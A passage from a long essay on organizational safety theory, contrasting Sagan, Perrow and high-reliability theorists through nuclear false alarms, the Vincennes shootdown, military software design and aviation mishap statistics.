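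The chance of this was small, because a falling aircraft was likely to land in an empty part of Greenland, and losing contact with Thule would not have led automatically to war. The case is better evidence that the safeguards depended on one another than that the world came close to disaster in 1968. It also illustrates Perrow's complaint about backups well, since the Air Force had put a plane full of fuel and bombs above its radar station to make the warning system more reliable.

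The crash did change policy. Within days Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara ordered nuclear weapons off planes on airborne alert, as *The Broken Arrow Project* recounts, and the Air Force later ended the flights. But there had already been a similar warning in 1966, when another armed bomber crashed at Palomares in Spain. The Navy team that searched for its bombs also went to Greenland.

### False attacks in 1979 and 1980

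On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD's headquarters in Colorado showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command center. Ten fighters took off, and the plane from which the president was supposed to direct a nuclear war took off without him. The alarm ended after officers found that satellites and radars had detected no launches.

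The Pentagon told reporters that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified records, gives a more complicated account. NORAD had been testing software on its warning computers, and data from a simulated attack had passed into the live display for reasons nobody understood. NORAD's commander later admitted that technicians could not reproduce the failure. NORAD had known that testing on a live system was risky, but its request for a separate computer had failed for "lack of funds".

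In March 1980 the commander reported that NORAD had introduced "stringent safeguards". The system produced three more false alerts within three months. The most serious came on June 3. NORAD constantly sent routine messages to the other command centers, partly to show that the lines were working. These messages normally reported zero missile launches. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of the zeros with twos. The other centers received reports of two missiles and then 200, and bomber crews started their engines. NORAD kept its computers running over the next few days to find the fault, which recurred on June 6, and bomber crews started their engines again. A White House memorandum, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), records that officials contained this second alarm at a lower level and that the president's command aircraft stayed where it was.

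NORAD had learned some things. It did not launch fighters in June, and afterward it got the separate test computer that it had failed to get before. Engineers also added alarms to make staff check an incoming warning. But Secretary of Defense Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect chip fail again, and that an unrelated fault might cause another false alert someday. Brown relied on "human safeguards", meaning officers who checked the computers' reports against the sensors, and said there was no chance that anyone would take irreversible action.

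Sagan thought Brown's assurance was too confident. Officers might have reacted differently if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or the two countries had been in a crisis. The assurance also covered only the American side. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, a US official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards were as good.

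### Safety competes with other goals

These episodes support four objections that Sagan made to high-reliability theory. One is that leaders who sincerely fear an accident also have other goals. He borrowed from organizational research the idea of an "organized anarchy," an organization that has inconsistent goals, whose members only partly understand its technology, and in which different people take part in decisions at different times. Solutions can be matched to problems almost by chance, which is why scholars also call this the "garbage can" model.

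An air force is much more orderly than that, but the US Air Force did have conflicting goals. Its leaders kept armed bombers in the air after Palomares because they wanted some to survive a surprise attack. The refusal to buy NORAD a test computer was a more ordinary choice between safety and money. People who cared about preventing nuclear war could have made either decision.

The same conflict shaped war plans. In the late 1970s planners added an option to launch missiles while a Soviet attack was still on its way, before warheads could destroy them in their silos. In a 1979 memorandum (National Security Archive, 2019), Lieutenant Colonel William Odom of the White House national security staff objected that warning systems were "just not good enough" to show that American missiles were under attack. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair later argued that the option weakened an older safeguard,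 the requirement to confirm that an attack was happening. The option protected the missiles but made a mistaken launch more likely, so a leader who cared only about avoiding accidents would probably not have chosen it.

### What a backup is worth

Sagan also argued that backups can make a system less safe. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) explains why engineers still value them so highly. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer from unreliable parts by giving the same information to several machines and accepting the answer most of them return. Engineers then realized they could multiply the failure rates of separate parts to demonstrate a level of reliability that no laboratory test could confirm.

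If two checks each fail 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000 times (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

Now suppose that a tenth of each check's failures, or 0.1 percent of all cases, come from a cause that disables both checks. The remaining failures, 0.9 percent for each check, are still independent, so they coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total probability of joint failure is then 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 925, which is almost eleven times what simple multiplication gives.

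The same method shows how much a third check would help if the shared cause disabled that one as well:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two checks fail together | Three checks fail together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| A twentieth | about 1 in 1,700 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| A tenth | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the checks have a tenth of their failures in common, adding a third check helps very little. Halving the number of shared failures helps far more, even with only two checks. These figures are illustrative, because nobody knows the true overlap for a nuclear warning system. This is a large part of the problem, since the calculation depends heavily on the overlap and engineers often cannot measure it.

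Downer gives examples of experts who guessed wrong. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. On the first flight of Europe's Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, a guidance computer shut down when its software produced a number too large to handle. Control passed to an identical computer with the same software, which shut down for the same reason.

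A system with backups also needs a way to decide when to use them and which source to believe. That mechanism can itself fail, and giving it a backup only moves the problem to another part. In a warning system, people do much of this work, and their screens can mislead them. In November 1979 three command centers showed the same attack, which might have looked like independent confirmation. But all three displays depended on NORAD's computer, so their agreement proved nothing. The satellites and radars were much more independent, and the alarm ended because they detected no attack. The episode therefore supports Sagan's warning about false confidence, but it also shows that redundancy can work when the sources are more independent.

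Missile warning also faces the always-never dilemma, because it can fail by missing an attack or by reporting one that does not exist. Adding a second sensor that can raise the alarm on its own makes a missed attack less likely, but it nearly doubles the rate of false alarms, from 1 percent to almost 2 percent if each sensor raises a false alarm 1 percent of the time. Commanders can reduce false alarms by requiring both sensors to agree, but then they will miss an attack if either one fails to detect it.

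Sagan later extended the argument to guards at nuclear plants. In an article quoted by Farnam Street, he wrote that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". Extra guards may share a weakness, leave the work to each other, or encourage managers to take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it grew and found support for two of these three hypotheses.

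In *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn reasonably replied that Sagan's reasoning shows managers should think carefully before adding guards, but not that more guards would bring no substantial benefit. The same applies to nuclear warning. In the table, two checks that share a tenth of their failures still fail together only about one-ninth as often as a single check fails.

### Discipline, secrecy and blame

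High-reliability theorists value strong shared habits, and few organizations instill them more thoroughly than an armed force. Sagan's third objection was that the resulting loyalty can work against safety. His book describes Air Force officers who tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders, and an unstable pilot who deliberately turned on both arming switches for his aircraft's nuclear bombs. The officers' case is more revealing because a man who thinks his highest duty is to be ready for war may treat a safety lock as an obstacle. Strict training in the importance of the mission could make this more likely.

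Applying the military model to civilian work is also politically difficult. A force can demand obedience and isolation partly because its members have given up some ordinary freedoms. A democracy would not accept such restrictions in most civilian workplaces, and Perrow doubted that the model could apply there.

Discipline also makes it easier to hide faults from outsiders. Official histories left out some crashes of nuclear-armed bombers. The flights over Thule were secret, so ordinary Danes could hardly object to the risk. Denmark, which owned Greenland, publicly banned nuclear weapons from its territory. The National Security Archive's *Greenland "Green Light"* shows that the Danish prime minister had secretly acquiesced in American deployments, while other Danish officials worried about an accident.

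Sagan's evidence for this objection is weaker than his evidence about backups. A few cases show that disciplined people sometimes defeat safeguards, but they don't show whether discipline makes this more likely. Discipline may also have helped at Volk Field, where the pilots stopped when an officer signaled to them.

His fourth objection was that people who fear blame, or want to protect their organization, distort the lessons of an accident. They may fail to report it, deny responsibility, or rewrite its history. The November 1979 alarm is good evidence of this. Officials first blamed a person with the wrong tape. A State Department cable told NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert, but according to Sagan there had been no such alert.

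When Senator Gary Hart visited NORAD and asked why nobody had told the president, officers replied that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. Their account is hard to reconcile with records published by the National Security Archive, according to which NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway".

Marshal Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that complacency about them disturbed him. When Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained about the November alarm, the American reply called his message "inaccurate and unacceptable" and insisted that US forces were under reliable control. An organization can learn privately from a problem it denies in public, as NORAD evidently did to some extent. But officials who have just told an adversary that nothing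 is wrong will find it harder to ask for money to fix the problem.

*Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* (Milan, 2016) quotes a closing passage in which Sagan wrote that the military had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should reasonably have expected. He thought the problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence.

### Do the theories compete?

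The book caused an argument about what each side had claimed. In 1993 the sociologist Lee Clarke reviewed it in *Sociological Forum* under a title that paired Dr. Strangelove with Dr. Pangloss, Voltaire's incurable optimist. Clarke thought Sagan's stories destroyed the rational-choice theory of deterrence, which treats a nuclear state as a single actor that weighs costs and benefits. A state's forces may do things that none of its leaders chose, as when a bear and a badly wired klaxon sent armed planes toward a runway.

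In 1994 the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published an exchange among La Porte, Rochlin, Perrow and Sagan. Perrow praised Sagan for bringing the organizational theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". La Porte titled his article "A Strawman Speaks Up". He and Rochlin objected to Sagan's and Perrow's picture of them as optimists who thought good management could rule out accidents, and La Porte denied that the two theories were rivals. Sagan called for a more political theory of reliability that would consider the interests of the people who run dangerous systems.

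La Porte was right that both theories can be true at once. Excellent training might give an organization a tenth as many accidents as its rivals, while its design might still cause one every fifty years. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, likewise described the Berkeley group as choosing to study places where a normal accident was always possible. On this view, Perrow explains why accidents remain possible and the Berkeley group explains how people prevent them.

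But the theories do compete when somebody has to decide what to do. After the Thule crash, the Air Force could improve the training of bomber crews or stop flying armed bombers over the radar station. Better training follows naturally from high-reliability theory, and ending the flights from Perrow's. If one accident could kill millions of people, delaying it by fifty years is not good enough. La Porte and Rochlin could avoid this conflict because they were describing successful organizations, but a government that used their work to justify keeping thousands of weapons on alert could not avoid it.

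In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Rijpma (1997) tried to resolve the dispute between the theories by asking how complexity and coupling affect the practices meant to increase reliability, and vice versa. The theories sometimes conflicted and sometimes reached similar conclusions about the same event. Studying these effects seems better than choosing one theory over the other. A second radar that uses different technology may make warning much safer, but a second display that draws on the same computer may only make people more certain of a mistake.

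High-reliability theory is as hard to refute as Perrow's, because its supporters can respond to any accident by saying that the organization was not highly reliable. Sagan partly avoided this problem by predicting, before he searched the archives, that he would find safeguards interacting and officials misreporting failures. The archives could have contained little evidence of either. But he had no comparison group, and any large organization's files will contain plenty of mistakes if someone searches for them. His test would have been stronger if he had been able to show that less complex or more loosely coupled parts of the same forces had fewer near misses for the amount of work they did.

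### What a near miss proves

Since no accidental nuclear war has occurred, Sagan had to rely heavily on near misses, which both sides can cite as evidence. At Volk Field, a wiring fault sent nuclear-armed planes toward takeoff before an officer stopped them, so pessimists can point to the fault and optimists to the officer's intervention. Sagan called this problem a "Catch-22" because the more near misses he found, the more often the system had apparently worked. He accepted that near misses alone could not decide between the theories.

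The two readings concern different quantities, how often a dangerous situation arises and how often the last safeguard fails, and the risk of disaster depends on both. A near miss raises the estimate of how often danger arises, but it also counts as a success for the last safeguard, so the estimate of total risk may rise or fall.

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 show how much depends on the second quantity. Besides the four already described, the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts one on October 3, 1979, when a warning system wrongly reported a submarine missile off Oregon. Colonel Odom wondered how to use the four or five minutes that seemed to remain. That makes five false alarms in about eight months. If false alarms came five times a year and officers mistook one in a thousand for a real attack, they would make that mistake about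 once in 200 years. If they mistook one in a hundred, they would make it about once in 20 years. Five correct judgments are too few to tell which error rate is closer to the truth.

Only some of these events ended because the organization caught the error. In 1979 and 1980 officers compared the warnings with separate sensors, as the system's designers had intended, so high-reliability theorists can fairly count those as recoveries. Volk Field was also a recovery, but an improvised one that depended on a man reaching the runway in time. At Moorestown the radar that should have checked the report was not working, and NORAD learned the truth by waiting to see whether Florida would be hit. At Thule the empty bomber missed the radar station by luck, with nobody steering it, so it would be a mistake to count that as a success for the organization.

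The same event can also include both a failure and a recovery. The officers in June 1980 judged the warning correctly, but the organization had already let a second series of false alerts occur within a year of the first. Weick and his colleagues treated close attention to near misses as a mark of a reliable organization. By that standard, the important evidence is what people changed afterward, and the nuclear forces' record is mixed. They eventually stopped flying armed bombers on airborne alert and built the separate test computer, but in each case only after something had gone wrong twice.

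### Later reassessments

Much of the later discussion accepted Sagan's point about politics without accepting that nothing could be done. Pidgeon (1997), in *The limits to safety?*, agreed that political processes, especially blame, corrupt learning. But he thought such problems needed political solutions, and gave examples from aviation's safety monitoring systems. This is more hopeful than Sagan's account, although an airline can share reports of its mistakes much more freely than a nuclear force can.

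Others have questioned Perrow's explanation while agreeing that accidents continue. Le Coze (2015), in *1984–2014. Normal Accidents. Was Charles Perrow Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, reopened the question of whether Perrow had put too much weight on technology. Sagan's evidence gives some support to this criticism, because two non-technological factors, a shortage of money and a wish to protect reputations, contributed to the trouble at NORAD.

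Sagan did not become more optimistic. Years later, in *On the Brink*, a review of the journalist Eric Schlosser's book on nuclear accidents, he wrote that "accidents will happen" and that US policy too often seemed to assume otherwise. He thought no reasonable nuclear policy required more than a thousand weapons ready for rapid launch. *A Limit to Safety* (Borrie, 2014), a paper for a conference of governments in Vienna, applied normal-accident theory to alert and launch systems and challenged the assumption that nobody had come close to using nuclear weapons.

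The theoretical dispute remains open. Haavik observed in *Debates and politics in safety science* (2021) that the main arguments had hardly changed and that critics still complained about poorly defined concepts. Some doubted that the two traditions differed enough in their basic assumptions to be rivals. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) thought the sociologists had been arguing too much among themselves and called for a three-way conversation that included engineers.

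## The case for looking at software design

Perrow and Sagan traced accidents to the structure of systems and the politics of organizations, while the Berkeley group traced safety to the habits of crews. Some safety engineers object that both sides treated the equipment as fixed. Someone decided how complex and tightly coupled each system would be, often many years before a crew used it, and could have decided differently.

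### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues made this objection in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, studies accidents involving software. The article criticizes Perrow for classifying whole industries instead of particular designs. His grid puts aircraft and nuclear weapons among the systems most prone to accidents, but airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has gone off by accident. Mining ranks lower on the grid and has always been dangerous. Perrow admitted that he might have judged how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make his argument circular.

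The comparison with mining is a little unfair, because Perrow was trying to explain accidents that arise from unforeseen interactions, and many deaths in mines have simpler causes. The point about design is stronger, because two nuclear plants can differ greatly in complexity and coupling even though both depend on the same physics. Leveson and her co-authors consider adding backups one of the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safer. Designers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or shape two plugs so that nobody can connect the wrong wires, and neither change makes the system more complex.

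The article is equally critical of the Berkeley group. On a carrier, a junior sailor can safely call off a landing because the sky around the ship is usually almost empty. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come dangerously close to a plane taking off from a crossing runway. This has happened, and because the pilot cannot see enough of the system to prevent it, the airport has to change its procedures or its runways.

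Leveson and colleagues treat safety as a problem of control. In their view, an accident happens when nothing keeps the system within safe limits, even if every part works. NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed this way. Its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines. The legs, software and engines all met their specifications, and a backup computer with the same software would also have shut off the engines.

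A person or computer that controls a system needs an accurate picture of its current state. Designers therefore have to tell users how they assumed people would operate the system, and users have to report what actually happens. If this exchange fails, a well-run crew can receive equipment that does not suit its work.

### Requirements fixed years in advance

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied this idea to military purchasing in *Machine Failing* (2024), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*. His software development lifecycle theory holds that many military accidents begin with the way armed forces buy and develop software, which both older theories largely ignore.

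The US military has usually followed a "waterfall" model. Procurement officials and a contractor write down the requirements, and the contractor then designs, programs, tests and delivers the system, finishing each step before starting the next. The people who will operate the system have little say until the tests near the end. By then, changing the basic design would mean redoing years of work. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that found that 70 to 90 percent of decisions relevant to safety came at the concept stage. He thinks the model survives partly because established contractors profit from it and senior procurement officials grew up with it.

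He describes three ways this leads to accidents. The first is a confusing or error-prone interface. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, tested an early control panel for the Patriot air-defense missile and told Ding that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it. The second is that developers miss a weakness because they do not know how crews will use the system. The third is that people discover a fault but leave it in place because fixing it would cost too much or it is too late to do so.

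The failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in the final days of the 1991 Gulf War involved the last two problems. The battery failed to intercept a Scud missile, which hit a US barracks and killed 28 soldiers. Army investigators blamed a timing error in the software, which tracked missiles less precisely the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it.

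Ding argues that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause, and that better organization in the Army could not have prevented it. He is right about the cause, but better organization might have prevented the accident. If the specialists had warned crews to restart the computer regularly, the battery might have worked, and high-reliability theorists say that good organizations pass on such warnings quickly.

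### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

Ding's most instructive case is the USS Vincennes, a cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner on July 3, 1988. The ship carried Aegis, which combined a powerful radar with computers for tracking targets and firing missiles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what happened almost second by second.

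The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that military and civilian planes shared. The ship's radar detected the plane 47 nautical miles away. A sailor checked the published flight schedule and reported no match. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, he overlooked Flight 655 partly because the control room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and the flight was late.

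The sailor responsible for identifying aircraft, who had checked the schedule at his console, then received a military identification code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but his equipment was still set to receive signals from the distance of the airfield because he had to change that setting by hand. Unusual layers of air were carrying radio signals much farther than normal, so the code probably came from a military plane on the ground.

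Captain Will Rogers had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. He spent most of that time on the gunboats. One of the ship's guns jammed, and a sharp turn at 30 knots to aim the other threw books and equipment onto the control-room floor. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. An officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial plane, and Rogers raised his hand to show that he had heard.

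In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the decision, the officers heard that the plane was descending toward them. In fact it had been climbing since takeoff and was inside its assigned airway. Rogers fired two missiles, and all 290 people on board died. That August the Pentagon admitted the error but cleared the captain and his crew (*Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Los Angeles Times).

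### An unlucky combination

Normal-accident theory fits the false identification well. Three conditions that were harmless separately combined to make an airliner look like a fighter: an unadjusted setting, a layer of air that carried signals unusually far, and a military plane at a shared airfield. The crew had only minutes to discover the error.

Ding applies the theory to a different problem, the number that the computers used to label the plane. The Vincennes first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, which later became track 4131. The system may then have given the old number to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier far away. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have received the altitude of the Navy plane, which really was descending. Nancy Roberts and Kristen Dotterway examined this possibility in *The Vincennes Incident* (1995).

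The official investigators ruled out a mix-up of tracks because no two aircraft had held the number 4131 at once. But an operator could still have looked up the old number, 4474. The investigators' timeline shows that an operator selected it for five seconds about two minutes before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. This suggests a possible mix-up, but nobody has shown that the false report of a descent came from that operator.

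Ding thinks that even if the numbers did cause the mistake, the designers should have foreseen the danger and made the system alert operators when it changed a number. So Ding and Perrow disagree partly about how much designers can foresee. A programmer who had spent a week watching crews work might foresee an interaction that surprises a crew in combat.

### An inexperienced crew

High-reliability theory focuses on the people in the control room. The Vincennes had never been in combat. It left for the Gulf five days after receiving its orders and missed two exercises that ships normally completed first. Rogers had moved his best air-defense officer to a seat beside him, and that officer's replacement had learned the job mainly by doing it. Newsweek reporters, whom Ding cites, found that the officer directing the ship's weapons was uncomfortable with computers and stuck notes on his screen.

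But the Navy had given the ship its highest readiness rating, and the investigators judged the crew adequately trained. The crew's leaders also deferred to the people closest to the information, as high-reliability theorists recommend. Rogers relied on what operators told him because he thought they read the consoles better than he did. His air-defense adviser passed on the report of a descent without checking the altitude on his own console, and later said he "had no reason to doubt" the operators.

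Deference worked badly here because nobody combined it with reluctance to simplify, another of the recommended habits. Once the operators believed that the plane was an F-14, few people kept looking for evidence that it was not. Three others supported the report that the plane was descending, but Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they might not have concluded this independently. The extra listeners aboard the Vincennes may only have made the mistake more convincing, whereas a dozen listeners on a flight deck can catch a wrong setting because they know what the right one should be.

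A nearby frigate, the USS Sides, tracked the same plane. Some of its crew thought the plane was a commercial flight, and the captain judged it no threat. This suggests that a calmer crew could have interpreted the evidence correctly, although the Sides was not fighting gunboats and the plane was not flying straight toward it.

### A missing altitude trend

Ding begins his account in the 1970s, when the contractor RCA was developing Aegis. Matt Jaffe, an engineer there who had served on ships with similar equipment in Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but RCA left this out. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude. The smaller consoles showed it as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings and work out the trend in his head or on paper, even in battle.

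Jaffe told Ding that he had screamed at his boss about it, but he acknowledged that his managers had some good reasons to refuse. Screen space was limited, more information might overload the crew, and the radar's beam could make the trend unreliable. The Navy had not asked for the feature. Its advice came from senior officers on the project who had not operated such systems, and the Navy reviewed RCA's written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

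The tests were unlikely to expose the problem, and none required anyone to pick out an airliner during a gunfight. Government auditors, who did their interviews before the accident, found that RCA's test site at Moorestown, New Jersey, was on land and could not launch missiles. On the test ranges, threats came from a predictable direction, and crews could tell an attack was coming when other aircraft left the area.

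This makes a good case that the design contributed to the mistake, but how much the missing trend mattered is less clear. The correct altitude was available on the consoles, and a trend arrow would not have helped an officer who did not look at them. Senior officers also disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the report of a descent might have been "pivotal". Crowe thought it unlikely to have been decisive, since the plane was closing, had not answered the warnings and might have been part of the attack. If Crowe was right, a better display would probably not have saved the airliner.

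The investigators wrote that Aegis had "functioned as designed", and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Aegis was reliable in the engineers' sense, but it presented accurate data in a way that people under pressure could misread. Ding fairly criticizes the official report for mentioning Rogers more than 70 times and RCA never. The investigators did recommend two design changes, an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the identification equipment follow the selected aircraft, but they did not ask why the Navy had bought a system without these features.

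The three theories explain different parts of the disaster, but all largely leave out the decisions that put the ship where it was. Ding notes that the Vincennes was in Iranian waters, and he cites Sagan's view that "hair trigger" rules of engagement helped make the shooting possible. A better display, a calmer crew or a simpler system might have helped, but so might an order to stay farther from the gunboats.

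### An airlift in Kabul

Ding also wanted a case in which different methods had produced a better result. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, as the Taliban took control of Afghanistan. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with a planning tool from Kessel Run, its own software group. Kessel Run's programmers released small changes, watched how people used them and revised them. The group had replaced a Lockheed Martin project that began in 2006 and still had little contact with its users a decade later.

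The number of flights soon exceeded what the tool was built to handle, and it began having trouble loading. Within 12 hours the programmers made several repairs, testing them on a separate copy while liaison officers told them what the planners needed. Kessel Run's former leader said this would have been impossible if users had first seen the software as a finished product.

The tool might have failed for longer without iterative development, but the case is weak evidence that this approach prevents accidents. It covers one mission, and the software did fail at first. The likely consequences of failure were also much less serious than in a missile battery. A plane might have taken off without a tanker to refuel it and had to land somewhere that would not accept its passengers. Ding says that continuous updates may be unsuitable for nuclear command and control.

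He also argues that high-reliability theory cannot explain the success, because the operation was too short for continuous learning. But a team that improvises a solution with the people doing the work shows what Weick and his colleagues called commitment to resilience, so the Kabul case may support both theories.

### How far the evidence goes

Ding's other two cases are the friendly fire by Patriot batteries in 2003 and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain. All four cases are American, because he could not get similar interviews and records elsewhere. The lack of a comparison group is a bigger limitation. The waterfall model was so common that developers probably also used it for many weapons that have never caused a serious accident. To show that it makes accidents more likely, researchers would have to compare the accident rates of systems that crews helped to design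 with those of similar systems that crews did not.

Ding acknowledges that the causes also overlap, so he looks for hazards that people knew about, that came from the development process, and that neither added complexity nor could have been removed by training. The Dhahran case comes fairly close to meeting this standard. The Vincennes case is less clear, because the setting that the operator had to adjust by hand was a design flaw, but training could also have covered it, and it was part of an unforeseen combination of factors.

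Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, go further than Ding and argue that people usually knew about the hazards behind famous disasters but did not act on them. That is plausible, and it counts against treating such disasters as freak events. But every large project has a long list of known problems, most of which never cause a death, so the warning that mattered is much easier to pick out after the accident than before it.

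Iterative development can also add hazards. Each update changes a system the crew has already learned, and the update may interact with other parts in ways nobody has tested. Leveson and colleagues observe that even a change meant to improve safety has uncertain effects. They also simulated NASA's plans to return people to the Moon. In the simulation, pushing engineers to work faster made the design much less safe and shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because mistakes had to be corrected later. Attention to safety from the start saved time and money.

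Ding's argument combines two separate practices, listening to operators early and changing software often. The designers of Aegis could have consulted more sailors in the 1970s and then left the system alone for years, and a contractor can send out an update every week without ever talking to a crew. The Vincennes case supports early consultation, and Kabul shows the value of quick repairs when a failure is unlikely to kill anyone, but neither shows that frequent changes are safe in a weapon.

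### Where the three views part

The three views differ on several questions that evidence can help answer. Do accident records show that good organizations have controlled dangerous technology, or only that they have been lucky or had better equipment? Does reliability require technology that changes slowly, or can a force stay safe while its software changes every month? Do armed forces learn from their errors, as the Berkeley group hoped, or do blame and secrecy prevent it, as Sagan argued? Who should decide when events move fast: the commander who sees the whole situation, the operator who sees the details, or the designer who made part of the decision years earlier? How well must operators understand a system to notice that it is wrong? Will habits that keep a crew safe in peacetime still protect it in combat?

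## What accident records show

If good organization can keep dangerous technology safe, the effect should be visible in military aviation. The US services have counted their crashes and flying hours since the 1940s, so anyone can check whether flying became safer or the services flew less. Few other military hazards have such a long and detailed record.

### The Class A rate

The main measure counts Class A mishaps, the most serious category. A Class A mishap kills somebody or causes a permanent total disability, destroys an aircraft, or does damage above a set cost. The services divide the number of mishaps by the number of flight hours and multiply by 100,000:

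rate = (Class A mishaps ÷ flight hours) × 100,000

In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, Naval Safety Command (2025) counted 11 Class A flight mishaps in crewed Navy aircraft, a rate of 1.46 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 753,000 hours flown. The year before, the Navy had eight such mishaps in about 777,000 hours, a rate of 1.03. The rate rose by a slightly larger percentage than the number of mishaps because the Navy flew less.

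These figures leave out drones and accidents on the ground, and the official counts also change after publication. In November 2025, Naval Safety Command (2025) listed 14 Navy aviation mishaps of all kinds for the fiscal year, but by the following August, Naval Safety Command (2026) listed 12. With totals this small, removing two events can turn a sharp rise into a moderate one.

The cost threshold has changed too. It was $1 million in 2006, when Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward Zero Mishaps* reported a record low for the Air Force. It had risen to $2 million by 2014, according to the magazine's *Safest Year for Air Force Aviation*, and is now $2.5 million. An engine fire that did $1.5 million of damage would have counted in 2006 but not in 2014, so the change in definition caused part of any fall between those years. While the threshold stays fixed, inflation raises the count. Flying's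 *Naval Flight Mishaps On The Rise* points out that more expensive parts push more incidents over the threshold.

Combat losses are a bigger problem, because the services generally leave them out of mishap statistics. In April 2025 the carrier Harry S. Truman turned sharply to evade a missile from Houthi forces in Yemen, and a fighter fell overboard. The Navy treated this as a combat loss and left it out of the statistics, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy and Marine aviation accidents doubled amid Red Sea fight*. Yet the total for the same year includes a fighter allegedly hit by friendly fire.

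A force at war can report a falling accident rate while it loses more aircraft. By late May 2026, the Air Force had recorded 11 Class A mishaps that year, its lowest rate of the decade. It had also lost 14 aircraft, more than in an average full year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* attributes those losses to the war in Iran. The losses outnumber the mishaps probably because many were counted as combat losses, although one mishap can also destroy two aircraft.

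### A fiftyfold fall

None of these problems is large enough to account for the long-term improvement. The table combines figures from Naval Safety Command, Mehuron's *The Chart Page* (1998), and two short reports by Air & Space Forces Magazine, one of which is *USAF's Flying Mishap Rate Is Down*.

| Year | Force | Class A mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | Naval aviation | 83.3 |
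| 1953 | Naval aviation | 51.2 |
| 1975 | All services | about 4.3 |
| 1995–97 | All services | about 1.5 |
| 2006 | Navy | 1.51 |
| 2006 | Air Force | 0.90 |
| 2009 | Air Force | 0.80 |
| 2016–25 (average) | Navy | 1.00 |
| 2025 | Navy | 1.46 |
| 2026 | Navy | about 1.5 |

The last figure is an estimate. By August 25, 2026, the Navy had recorded nine flight mishaps at a rate of 1.36 per 100,000 flight hours, which implies about 662,000 hours. At that pace, it would have flown about 734,000 hours in the full year. *Navy Class A Aviation Mishaps Reach Decade High* (Amelia Walsh, 2026) reported that the Navy finished the year with 11 flight mishaps, which gives a rate of about 1.5.

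Over a career of 4,000 flight hours, a naval aviator could expect about two Class A mishaps at the 1953 rate, but would have about a 4 percent chance of one at the average rate for 2016 to 2025.

The Air Force improved just as dramatically. StrategyPage's *Attrition* (2006) lists about 1,500 accidents and more than 500 deaths in 1947, the year the service was founded, compared with 19 major accidents and one death in 2006. The accident rate fell steeply through the late 1940s and 1950s and then fairly steadily until 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Plague of Accidents*. Ten years later, the Air Force's chief of staff worried that the rate had reached a plateau.

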